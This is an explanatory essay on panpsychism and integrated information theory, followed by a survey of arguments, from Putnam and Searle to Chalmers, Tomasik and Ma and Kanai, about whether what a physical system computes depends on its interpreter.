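Universalists have the simplest principle, which is that every collection of particles is conscious. If the world contained only three particles, A, B and C, there would be seven conscious collections, made up of each particle by itself, the pairs AB, AC and BC, and the trio ABC. In general, a collection formed from n particles can include or leave out each one, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. One of these leaves out everything, so the number of collections is 2ⁿ − 1. Ten particles form 1,023 collections, and each further particle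 slightly more than doubles the number. Koch puts the number of atoms in a human brain at roughly 10²⁶. The number of collections they form has about 3 × 10²⁵ digits.

Roelofs and Kuske mention one possible exception, a collection whose parts do not interact at all, which might lack any unified consciousness. But gravity reaches everywhere, so in practice almost no collection fits this description.

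Roelofs accepts universalism because there is no natural place to draw a boundary. In *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?* (2021), Roelofs argues that an unbroken series of intermediate forms connects a brain with a rock, and that nothing fundamental appears or disappears at any point along it. Universalists need no boundary, but they have to accept a vast number of overlapping subjects. On this view, your brain is conscious, and so are your brain without one of its atoms and your brain together with a lamp.

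Most people find it absurd that a rock could be conscious. Roelofs and Buchanan reply that our intuitions about which things are conscious may be about particular forms of consciousness, such as thinking, seeing or wanting something. We are right that rocks have none of these. Attributing desires to a rock would mean positing a complexity that matches nothing in its structure or behaviour. But a rock could still have experience without desires or perceptions. On the panpsychist view, the computers that run a chatbot are also conscious, though not because of anything the program does. There is no reason to think their experience resembles what the text on the screen describes.

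This reply makes universalism easier to accept, but also less informative. If everything is conscious, someone who asks whether a snail is conscious presumably wants to know whether it has the unified, complex experience that a rock lacks. Universalists can say at once that the snail is conscious, but they then face the very similar question of whether it has that kind of experience, which can also have borderline cases.

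### Panpsychists who draw a line

Other panpsychists restrict which wholes are conscious, and they can borrow the restriction from almost any other theory of consciousness. A panpsychist might think, for example, that particles are conscious but that a large object is conscious only if it has a global workspace. Roelofs and Kuske observe that panpsychists tend to choose less demanding conditions than this. Physicalists are looking for something special enough to bring consciousness into existence, while panpsychists only need a reason to treat many conscious things as one.

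Biopsychist panpsychists believe that, apart from the fundamental things, only living organisms are conscious, because organisms actively maintain themselves as wholes. On this view, trees and bacteria are conscious but rocks and computers are not. Freya Mathews, who defends such a view, also counts the universe as conscious, because she regards it as a self-maintaining system. But life has borderline cases, so biopsychists must either accept borderline consciousness in some wholes or find an exact point at which chemistry becomes life.

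Another candidate comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much the parts of a system affect one another. If two lamps each switch at every step to the state the other was just in, setting one at random adds one bit of uncertainty about the other. The same holds in reverse, so the total is two bits. If each lamp just keeps its own state, the total is zero. In a larger system, theorists compare every way of dividing it into two parts and find the division across which the parts affect each other least, with an adjustment so that very uneven divisions aren't chosen automatically. *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, uses a simplified version in which Φ is the amount of influence across that division.

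IIT adds a rule called exclusion. Minds Online's *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* states that a system is conscious if and only if it has higher Φ than any of its parts and any larger system that contains it. Conscious systems therefore never overlap. If your brain contains a conscious system, the neurons in that system are not conscious, and neither is any crowd you are in.

IIT is not strictly a form of panpsychism, because it denies consciousness to the parts of conscious wholes. A water molecule is conscious while it floats in the air, and stops being conscious when your brain absorbs it. Some panpsychists therefore keep the view that basic matter is always conscious and use IIT only to determine when small subjects combine into a larger one. The table compares this version with the other two. (All three count fundamental particles as conscious.)

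| Is it conscious as a whole? | Universalism | Panpsychism limited to living things | Panpsychism with IIT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heap of sand | Yes | No | No |
| A water molecule in the air | Yes | No | Probably |
| A tree | Yes | Yes | Probably not, but its cells are |
| A crowd | Yes | No | Not unless it is more integrated than its members |
| An ordinary computer | Yes | No | At most very slightly |

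Under IIT, whether a system is conscious has a definite answer that doesn't depend on how an observer describes the system. Koch explains in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* that a neuron either belongs to a conscious whole or does not, and that there is no threshold of complexity at which experience switches on. Any system that satisfies the exclusion rule and has a Φ above zero has some experience, and the higher its Φ, the more conscious it is. Of all the scales at which the system could be described, from molecules to large groups of neurons, the one that counts is the one with the most integrated information.

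A line at zero is less arbitrary than a line at a workspace of size X − 500, because the difference between none and some is a natural one, as it is with mass. However, exclusion creates other sharp lines. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a group of people at a workshop who communicate more and more intensely. If a single extra message raised the group's Φ above that of its members, the group would become conscious and every member would become an unconscious zombie.

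IIT's supporters can answer part of Goff's complaint about such lines. The law about balloons was implausible because it contained arbitrary numbers, and "the system with the highest Φ is conscious" contains none. But the result is very hard to believe, because the members would lose all their experiences even though almost nothing in their brains had changed.

### Aaronson's conscious grid

Aaronson objects that high Φ is not enough for consciousness. His example is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, a calculation that engineers use to correct errors on CDs and DVDs. The matrix spreads information so that every set of outputs depends as much as possible on every other part of the input. Aaronson calculates that a version of this system has a Φ equal to half the information it contains. The system only evaluates a polynomial, but with about 10¹⁴ numbers in the list,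 its Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain.

Aaronson had to modify the matrix because, in its original form, every division of the system was equally weak, so the formula did not give a single value of Φ. He removed half of the rows and repeated each remaining row. This reduced the integration but made Φ well defined and large. He suspects a good measure would not behave this way. Tononi replied that Aaronson had not used the latest definition, but his defence did not depend on this.

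Instead, Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports Tononi's claim that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates is conscious if it is large enough. Each gate compares two inputs and signals whether they differ. According to Aaronson, the Φ of a grid with n gates is about √n, so a grid needs a hundred times as many gates to have ten times the Φ. If the same gates form a single line, Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

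Tononi defends the claim that the grid is conscious by arguing that common sense has often been wrong about nature, as it was about the sun going round the earth, and that we should judge a theory by how well it explains the facts. For instance, IIT can explain why people who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, even though it has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cerebral cortex. The modules of the cerebellum have few connections with one another. Tononi also invites Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The experience includes a great many places, each at some direction and distance from the others, even if it seems empty. Tononi thinks a physical grid has a causal structure that matches this arrangement.

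Aaronson replies that seeing a wall is different from being one. He adds that looking at a rope also gives us an experience of many ordered points, even though a line of gates isn't conscious according to IIT. His main argument is that part of what we mean by consciousness is that people have it and rocks don't. Similarly, if a new thermometer showed that boiling water is colder than ice, we would conclude that it doesn't measure temperature, because part of what we mean by heat is that boiling water has more of it than ice.

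That claim is doubtful because Schwitzgebel's definition by example deliberately leaves open which things other than people are conscious. Someone who says that a grid has experiences may well be wrong without misusing the word.

Aaronson's argument about the cerebellum is stronger. People who have lost it report that they are still conscious, so their consciousness doesn't depend on it. But this doesn't show that a working cerebellum has no experiences of its own. Tononi relies on the intuition that it has none, so he can't consistently dismiss the intuition that grids have none. The evidence supports IIT as an account of which brain regions contribute to the experiences people report, but no such evidence supports extending it from brains to grids. Aaronson accepts that Φ might be useful for identifying those regions, and might even be necessary for consciousness.

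In *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, Pautz (2015) argues that a grid with ten times your Φ should, according to the theory, have ten times your "amount of consciousness", but that it is unclear what this means. Universalists can believe that the grid is conscious without having to explain this, because they don't have to say that it is more conscious than a person.

### How small subjects could make a large one

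All these principles are about which wholes are conscious, but they don't explain how small subjects could combine into a large one. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and panpsychists generally consider it the hardest problem they face. William James illustrated it in 1890 with twelve men who are each given one word of a sentence. However closely they stand together and however hard each man thinks of his word, nobody will be conscious of the whole sentence.

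Sam Coleman argues that such combination is impossible, because a point of view consists partly in what it leaves out. Suppose one subject experiences only red and another only blue. A subject that contained both points of view would have to experience only red and also only blue.

Goff's objection is closer to the zombie argument. We can conceive of a creature that is physically identical to a person and made entirely of conscious particles, but has no experience as a whole. This is awkward for panpsychists, who usually reject physicalism because they can conceive of a person's body without consciousness. If being able to conceive of such a body shows that physical facts don't account for human consciousness, being able to conceive of Goff's creature should show that the experiences of particles don't account for it either. The objection doesn't affect the Russellian argument about intrinsic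 natures, but it weakens the claim that panpsychism explains why we are conscious.

Russellian panpsychists must also explain the variety of qualities we experience. Physicists recognise only a few basic properties, so these panpsychists tend to expect only a few basic kinds of experience, and it is hard to see how these could produce the smell of coffee, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Roelofs suggests that we can't recognise the basic kinds in our own experience because we never experience them separately. Patrick Lewtas instead posits a basic kind of experience for every basic quality we find in ours, which solves the problem but makes the theory much more complex.

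Most answers to the problem about subjects fall into four groups:

- Some panpsychists hold that human experience consists in the experiences of particles, suitably related, just as a party consists in people dancing and drinking. They need an account of the relation. Goff has proposed that a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", joins subjects into larger ones.
- Emergentists hold that small subjects cause a new, larger subject to exist. In some versions the small subjects survive, while in others, such as those of William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch, they fuse into the large one and cease to exist as separate subjects.
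- Cosmopsychists start with the whole universe as a single conscious subject and derive smaller subjects from it. They no longer have to build large minds from small ones, but they must explain how one mind could contain many.
- Coleman gives up conscious particles. On his view, basic matter has qualities such as those we find in colour and pain, but nothing experiences these qualities until they play the right role in an organism.

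The "party" view makes the fewest assumptions, but it is directly open to Goff's objection. We can't conceive of guests dancing and drinking without a party, but we do seem able to conceive of conscious particles without a conscious person. Positing a bonding relation that rules this out would help only if we understood the relation well enough to see why it does. Each such addition also weakens the argument that panpsychism is the simplest hypothesis about matter.

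Emergentists avoid the objection by accepting that large subjects are something new. But a new fundamental thing in the brain would presumably have effects of its own, and Papineau argues that neuroscientists and cell biologists have found no sign of any. Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson (2022), in *Notes to Panpsychism*, also point out that if brute laws can connect the experiences of particles with ours, they could just as well connect nonconscious matter with our experiences, and conscious particles would be unnecessary. *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?* describes the resulting dilemma, in which one kind of panpsychism seems to inherit the problems of physicalism and the other those of dualism. It proposes a hybrid of the two kinds.

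IIT's exclusion postulate implies that there is one subject in your head, not millions, and specifies when a new subject appears. Koch thinks IIT has already solved the combination problem, but exclusion doesn't explain why many experiences should become one just because Φ is higher for the whole than for its parts. That connection could still be a brute law, and Goff's imagined creature would still be conceivable.

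Panpsychists generally agree that nobody has a fully adequate solution to the combination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their situation to Darwin's, since modern genetics developed only many decades after he and Alfred Russel Wallace formulated natural selection. But Darwin had much independent evidence for evolution. Much of the case for panpsychism is that it would explain human consciousness, and it doesn't do that while the combination problem remains unsolved.

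### Can anyone test panpsychism?

The biologist Jerry Coyne complains in *Panpsychism again?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) that nothing in panpsychism is testable. We learn that other people are conscious from their reports, their behaviour and the similarity of their brains to ours, but we can't ask an electron or a tardigrade whether it is conscious.

Goff answers this type of objection in *Can Panpsychism be Tested and Does It Matter?* (Conscience and Consciousness). Nobody has observed consciousness outside a brain, but nobody has observed it inside one either. A surgeon who opens a skull sees tissue and no feelings. Failing to observe something counts against a theory only if the theory implies that we should have observed it, and panpsychists don't expect to see experiences in particles. We also can't require everything we believe in to be observable or supported by observation from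 the outside, because by that standard we shouldn't believe in consciousness at all. Each of us knows directly that we are conscious. Goff concludes that we should choose the theory that best accounts for both this fact and the results of science.

Goff is right that our failure to detect consciousness in electrons is not evidence against panpsychism. But his comparison between electrons and brains leaves out Coyne's point that people can describe their experiences, and that those descriptions vary with what happens in their brains. We have no comparable evidence for electrons, so panpsychists depend entirely on the philosophical arguments.

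Roelofs accepts that panpsychism and materialism predict the same public observations, and adds that if this made panpsychism meaningless, materialism would be meaningless too. The only difference Roelofs sees is over a private observation, each person's awareness of being conscious. Panpsychists would expect this, while materialism, in Roelofs's view, gives no reason to expect it. Materialists will disagree, and so will anyone who doubts that conscious particles explain conscious people.

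Scientists sometimes choose between theories that predict the same observations. Physicists preferred Einstein's special relativity to Lorentz's earlier theory, for example, because it was simpler. Panpsychists hope to defend their theory on the same grounds, but it is much less clear that theirs is simpler once they add whatever they need to explain how small subjects combine into larger ones.

Some versions of panpsychism are easier to test than others. If emergentists are right, careful study of the brain might reveal effects that the laws governing its particles don't predict. Supporters of IIT make predictions about which brain regions contribute to the experiences people report. But no experiment of either kind could show whether universalists or biopsychists are right about a rock, because both expect a conscious rock to behave exactly like a nonconscious one.

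## Whether what a system computes depends on the interpreter

Panpsychists believe that matter is conscious because of what it is in itself. Computational functionalism, a very different theory, could also imply that rocks are conscious. It holds that a system is conscious if it carries out the right computation, whatever the system is made of. Suppose we can interpret any object as carrying out any computation. Then a rock carries out the computation that makes you conscious, so either the rock is conscious or consciousness is not a matter of computation.

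This rock would have a far richer mind than universalists believe. Roelofs and Buchanan can say that a rock has no desires, because nothing in its structure corresponds to them. But if we can find every computation in the rock, we can find everyone's desires there too. Functionalists could reply that the rock is conscious only relative to certain interpretations, but it is hard to believe that whether a toothache hurts depends on how someone else describes it. Most functionalists instead deny that we can interpret objects so freely.

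### One circuit, two computations

What a device computes can depend on how we interpret it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a logic gate with two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

| First input | Second input | Output | Reading with 5 V as "true" | Reading with 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
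| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR.

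Brian Tomasik gives a similar example with numbers on his website, Reducing Suffering. A machine that receives 0001 twice and returns 0010 seems to add 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that all such alternative computations happen whenever one of them does. A computer that thought of one number would therefore think of every number in some range at the same time, although its screen shows only one.

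However, our freedom to reinterpret the gate is limited. One of the four rows in its truth table has a different output from the other three, and no consistent relabelling changes that. Even if we choose the meaning of 5 volts separately for each wire, we get only 8 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. We never get "exactly one input is true", because that function is true in two rows and false in two. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that the number of consistent readings shrinks as circuits become more complex. Finding every computation in a rock requires a much freer method of interpretation.

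### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam provided one in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. He had done more than any other philosopher to establish computational functionalism in the 1960s and 1970s, and he now argued against it. His argument concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite list of states and rules for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

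1. Divide the period into seven intervals of one minute.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. Each interval therefore has its own range of physical states. Call these ranges s₁ to s₇.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between two states and so goes through ABABABA.
4. Define the physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
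5. Read *a* as A and *b* as B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA.

The same method works for any other sequence of states. Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because an object such as a rock lacks the right ones. He argued that any object that has them implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. If he is right, functionalism is no better than behaviourism, because two systems that behave alike would have the same mind whatever happened inside them.

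John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. He concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physical things. This changed his view of his own Chinese Room argument, in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. According to Preston, in 1992 Searle withdrew his earlier assumption that computers follow syntactic rules. He now thought the claim that the brain is a digital computer was too unclear to be true or false.

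Bishop (2002) used Putnam's construction to argue against machine consciousness in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He begins with an example from Alan Turing, a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a brake stops it. Its next position depends on the brake, so its possible histories branch. But if the brake stays off, the wheel goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter such as a car's milometer goes through the same sequence as it counts from 1 to 6, if we read 1 and 4 as the first position, 2 and 5 as the second, and 3 and 6 as the third.

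Bishop then imagines a robot that is supposed to be conscious because of its program. If we fix everything its sensors receive from when we switch it on until we switch it off, the program also goes through a single sequence of states, which we can map onto a counter or a rock. If going through these states is enough for the robot to have its experiences, the counter and the rock have them too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no computer is conscious merely because of the program it runs.

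### What the rock would have done

Some critics object that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a natural physical state. If having a mind is an objective matter, this objection works only if the distinction between natural and unnatural states is objective too, and Chalmers sees no objective distinction that would exclude the rock. He objects instead that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence, whereas a system that implements an automaton has to follow the automaton's rules.

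First, a system must reliably follow the rules of the computation it implements. The rock went from *a* to *b* because of the exact conditions around it that day. If a gust of wind had cooled it at 12:01, it might have entered a state we had never assigned to anything. In a real implementation, *a* leads to *b* however the system came to be in *a*.

The system must also be able to follow the rules it happens not to use. If one of those rules is that C leads to D, then the rock must be such that it would have gone into the state for D if it had been in the state for C. Putnam's construction doesn't even specify which physical state corresponds to C. Chalmers points out that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a thinking system, because it could not have gone through any other sequence.

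Chalmers then shows that these requirements are easy to meet for automata without inputs. An object needs only a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. We read the clock's states as the automaton's actual history when the dial is at 1, and as the history that would have started from some unused state when the dial is at 2. We add dial positions in the same way until we have covered every state. Most physical objects contain parts that work as a clock and a dial. Putnam was therefore nearly right about automata without inputs, but Chalmers thinks this shows only that they are too simple to describe a mind.

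Adding inputs and outputs doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, one machine might return 0 for every number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then returns 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it implements the same automaton as the second. By the same reasoning, two people who behaved alike would have the same mind if each carried a video camera and a dial.

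Chalmers concludes that the automaton's states must have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each part of a state corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of parts. A machine with 20 on-off parts has more than a million possible states, and an object implements it only if the object would behave correctly from each of them. Seven minutes of a rock's history contain only six transitions, which is too few to show that the rock meets this requirement.

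Some false implementations remain possible in principle. We could build a system in which every part records the previous states of all the other parts, and then interpret these records however we liked. But a system with three such parts would triple in size at every step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so it couldn't last more than a moment. Chalmers would still like to exclude such systems in principle, but he admits that he has no exact condition for doing so. His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since computers often move data from one place in memory to another.

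On this account, whether an object implements an automaton doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. An observer can still choose which of several automata to describe. A brain implements many at different levels of detail, and Chalmers accepts that one computer could implement two automata that are each sufficient for a mind, and so have two minds. Shagrir regards such cases as evidence against the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, though they are much less surprising than a rock having every mind.

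### Branches that never run

Bishop replies that what a system would have done can't affect what it experiences. He imagines a robot, R1, that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. R1's complete program satisfies Chalmers's requirements. Bishop then deletes the branches that the program doesn't take, one by one, until only a single sequence of steps is left. The resulting robot, R2, goes through the same states as R1 and makes the same reports. If only R1 sees red, then deleting instructions that the robot never used must at some point have changed its experience.

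Appealing to borderline consciousness doesn't answer Bishop. The experience could then disappear gradually instead of at one particular deletion, but the deletions change nothing that happens in the robot, so a gradual change would be as puzzling as a sudden one.

Chalmers objects that R2, unlike R1, is no longer sensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that if damage made R1's image memory hold a picture of a red square whatever was in front of the camera, R1 would become insensitive to what it was looking at, but its experience of red could not have changed. This answer is weaker than the argument about deletion. Chalmers had already considered people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, and pointed out that their brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex. The damaged R1 would likewise respond if the contents of its image memory changed,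 but R2 would not.

The argument about deletion has persuaded people who don't share Bishop's conclusion. Tomasik, a functionalist, imagines a complex program that Chalmers would count as conscious. He runs it on one input, replaces its variables with their values from that run, and removes the unused branches. He finds it hard to believe that the shortened program is less conscious when it performs nearly the same operations. Tim Maudlin gave a similar argument in 1989, and Chalmers acknowledged that it needed a detailed answer.

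According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the problem arises because what a system computes depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, while experience seems to depend only on what does happen. Even if Chalmers is right that rocks don't run word processors, functionalists who follow him therefore still need to explain how possibilities that never occur contribute to experience.

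But even if R2 is conscious, it doesn't follow that a rock is. A program without branches can still add two stored numbers, and the result comes from both. Nothing in the rock corresponds to the two numbers or to the addition until we choose a mapping. A functionalist could therefore agree with Bishop that unused branches are irrelevant, and still require the parts of a conscious system to affect one another in the way the program specifies. But it is hard to say what "affect" means here without mentioning what would have happened if one of the numbers had been different.

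### Weighting the interpretations

Tomasik agrees with Searle that no interpretation is uniquely correct, but he thinks some are much more natural than others. Anyone with enough imagination can "carve out" the shape of a table in any large block of matter. We still take tables to be a matter of structure, and we don't conclude that every block is a table. We call something a table when that is a natural way to describe it, and Tomasik thinks we should treat computations similarly.

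He therefore counts every interpretation, but not equally. Let p be a physical system, i an interpretation of it, and c(p,i) the computation that p carries out under i. Let V(c) be the moral value of a computation, which is negative if it amounts to suffering. Finally, let w(p,i,c) be the weight of the interpretation, with the weights for each system adding up to 1. Then:

value of p = Σᵢ V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i,c(p,i))

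Tomasik suggests making w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates a full physical description of the system into the states of the computation. The program for a contrived mapping has to contain much of the computation, so it is long and the mapping gets very little weight.

Suppose that an object has only two interpretations, with K = 10 and K = 30. Before scaling, their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so the shorter mapping gets 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times as much weight. After scaling, the weights are about 0.999999 and 0.00000095. If the shorter mapping describes a mild pleasure worth +1, and the longer one describes agony worth −1,000, the value of the object is about +0.999. The agony would have to be over a million times as bad as the pleasure is good for the total to be negative. Interpreting a rock as a person in agony would take a mapping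 far longer than 30 bits, and each further bit would halve its weight.

Besides considering simplicity, Tomasik would give more weight to interpretations under which the system behaves reliably and would have responded correctly to other inputs. But because of his doubts about deleting unused branches, he doesn't insist that interpretations without these features get no weight.

A complex system's behaviour can also favour one reading over another. Tomasik describes a learning agent that keeps taking an action after receiving the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, but stops after the same action brings 1111, 1011 and 1000. In ordinary binary notation, the later rewards are 15, 11 and 8, higher than the earlier 3, 6 and 7, so it would be strange for the agent to stop. In a common notation for signed numbers, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8, so stopping makes sense.

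Tomasik sees a serious problem with his own formula, which gives the most weight to very simple computations. For example, we can read any physical process as implementing an automaton that moves once from one state to another, by calling everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. This mapping is extremely short and completely reliable, so the computation gets a high weight. Tomasik suggests that such computations may have so little value that their weight doesn't matter, or that they may dominate ethics, since they occur everywhere and minds like ours are rare.

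The formula has the same effect on a human brain. The mapping on which you are in pain is much longer than the one that only distinguishes before noon from after noon. Since the weights for your brain must add up to 1, trivial mappings get nearly all the weight, and your pain counts for almost nothing unless its value is enormous. This is a strong reason not to use length alone. Tomasik also considers weighting each mapping by how well its computation predicts the system's exact behaviour, as scientists do with theories. The noon mapping would then get little weight. But with enough data, the best "computation" might just be the laws of physics, which wouldn't tell us which systems contain minds.

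The length of a mapping also depends on the language we write it in. If a language makes one mapping 20 bits shorter, that mapping's weight before scaling becomes about a million times larger. Tomasik can accept this because he thinks sentience is something we attribute to systems and that there is no deeper fact for the weights to match. Anyone who believes in such a fact needs a reason to prefer one language to another, just as Chalmers thought Putnam's critics needed an objective difference between natural and unnatural states.

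### Is computation only a description?

Others argue that because computation depends on interpretation, it cannot be what makes anything conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description". Voltages vary continuously, and someone has to divide them into a finite set of meaningful symbols before any computation can take place. Lerchner believes that only a being with experiences can do this, and that computation therefore presupposes consciousness and can't produce it. He does not claim that only living things can be conscious, but he argues that if a machine were conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not its program.

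Bishop and Nasuto defend the same conclusion against philosophers who regard computation as a real property of certain mechanisms. One of these philosophers, Marcin Miłkowski, argues that natural selection can give part of a brain a function without any engineer or interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto agree that this rules out many absurd descriptions. But they argue that evolution selects mechanisms for what they do, and that several incompatible computational descriptions will still fit the same mechanism, as AND and OR both fit the gate. They also give the example of a chess program connected to a row of coloured lights in an art installation. In their view, what the program is doing depends on how people use it.

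Bishop and Nasuto's own theory is that consciousness depends on metabolism, the process by which an organism keeps producing and repairing its own parts. They cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The robot showed no sign of understanding or independent agency, which Bishop and Nasuto attribute to its lacking the metabolism of a whole organism. But a culture of neurons also lacks the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have predicted the same result.

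Describing metabolism also requires choices, since biologists must decide where an organism ends and which chemical changes count as repair. If such choices make computation relative to an observer, they should make metabolism relative too. Tomasik makes the same point about theories that identify pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres, because someone using a sufficiently contrived mapping could find the structure of those fibres in other matter. Bishop and Nasuto can answer that organisms really do maintain themselves, however we describe it, but functionalists can likewise say that some systems really do have the causal organisation that they describe as a computation.

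### What relabelling leaves unchanged

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop this answer in detail. They accept that labels such as "1" and "true" depend on an observer, and that a theory which based consciousness on labels would fail. The same changing voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or stock prices. But whatever we call it, a high voltage either opens the next switch in a circuit or doesn't. Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that a computational property must meet if it is to be relevant to consciousness:

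- The property must not depend on labels. It must stay the same when we rename the variables of the system without changing how it works.
- The property must belong to an organised set of variables that constrain one another, and this organisation must show in how the system responds when someone intervenes on them.

"Computes AND" fails the first condition because it becomes "computes OR" when we swap the labels. Under either labeling, the output differs from its usual value for exactly one combination of inputs.

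To illustrate the second condition, Ma and Kanai compare a Hopfield network with a lookup table. A Hopfield network is a set of connected units that settle into one of several stored patterns. If you change a few units, the others usually restore the pattern, but if you change enough of them, the network settles into a different one. A lookup table could match the network's output for every input, but it fails the second condition because no stored patterns would correct a change to its contents. A metal strip that bends when it gets warm also fails, because its simplest description has only one variable, its temperature, and so no variables can constrain one another.

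These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Ma and Kanai do not suggest that a Hopfield network is conscious. They leave the question of which organised systems are conscious to theories of consciousness, and they leave open whether the relevant organisation could exist in a digital computer.

To apply the conditions, someone must first decide where the system begins and ends, which variables to measure and which interventions to consider. Lerchner objects that choosing the permissible interventions is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system. If a neuroscientist divides a brain into regions and predicts that stimulating one will silence another, the prediction may fail. Ma and Kanai argue that once we have made these choices, we can use a mathematical criterion to select the right level of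 detail based on the system's own behaviour. One such criterion is to choose the level at which interventions give the most information about what will happen next.

This answers the claim that all computational descriptions are as arbitrary as labels, but it doesn't show that there is always exactly one correct description. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that a system doesn't determine its own boundary, and that different criteria can pick out different levels of detail in the same system. Experiments can rule out descriptions that make false predictions, but several descriptions may make true ones. For example, a heart is both a pump and an electrical oscillator. If a brain had the organisation that consciousness requires under one successful description but not under another, we would need a theory of consciousness to determine which description mattered.

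The remaining problem is much smaller than Putnam's. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) similarly concludes that his argument defeats theories based on labels but not theories based on a system's own dynamics. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) excludes Putnam-style examples on related grounds, because relabelling a wall's states afterwards does not make the wall give independent responses to different inputs.

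However, causal requirements may not be enough without further limits on how we map a system to a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses work by Sutter and colleagues that amounts to an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Philosophers had presumed that causal requirements would prevent such arguments. One possible remedy is to consider what a system's states represent as well as what they cause. This would help functionalists only if what a state represents doesn't depend on an interpreter.

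The dispute with Lerchner is also partly about what kind of thing consciousness is. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that a simulated calculator really calculates. Whether a simulated brain is more like the storm or the calculator depends on the level of description at which consciousness occurs. If consciousness requires particular chemistry, a program can't supply that chemistry, even if there is an objective fact about what the program computes.

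### If every reading held an observer

The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica extends the problem of interpretation from computers to all of physics. In *Are observers reducible to structures?*, Stoica (2023) argues against the view that an observer is only a structure, meaning a set of relations and how they change.

In quantum mechanics, a vector of length 1 in an abstract space represents the state of the universe. To work out what the universe is like from this vector, we also need to know which mathematical operators represent the positions of particles, just as we need axes to give coordinates to an arrow on blank paper. But we can transform these operators into others that obey laws of exactly the same form. If we treat the new operators as positions, the same vector describes a different arrangement of matter. Some of these arrangements contain structures just like your brain, and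 if having the right structure is enough to be an observer, those structures are observers too.

Stoica's proof that they cannot all be observers has three steps. Suppose for simplicity that the state of the universe is the product of the observer's state and the state of everything else.

1. Some transformations leave the observer's state unchanged and alter the rest. With a suitable choice, an identical observer appears in any environment we like.
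2. These alternative readings are evenly distributed over the possible environments.
3. Therefore, across all the readings, there is no correlation between what the observer remembers and what is around her.

In Stoica (2025), *What makes you an observer?*, a woman remembers a red apple on her kitchen table. In other readings of the same physical state, a woman with exactly the same brain has a green apple in her kitchen, or no apple. If all of these women were observers, her memory would be no better than a guess. But we usually find what we remember when we go to the kitchen. Stoica concludes that only a tiny minority of these structures are observers, and that there must be more to an observer than structure.

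One might answer that natural selection would remove a creature with false memories, because it would soon die. Stoica replies that at every moment, infinitely many other readings would contain an identical creature with false memories. He replies similarly to the suggestion that the universe began in a very special, orderly state. Even if it did, other readings of the same state would not look orderly.

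Stoica's alternative observers are harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock. If a transformation preserves the laws of physics, the observers it produces follow those laws reliably and would have responded correctly to different inputs. The simplest way to exclude them is to require, as Chalmers does, that the parts of a conscious system occupy separate regions of space, and to specify that this means real space rather than the alternative "space" of another reading. Stoica would object that we cannot tell from relations alone which space is real. A functionalist can agree and say that which space is real is a further fact about the world.

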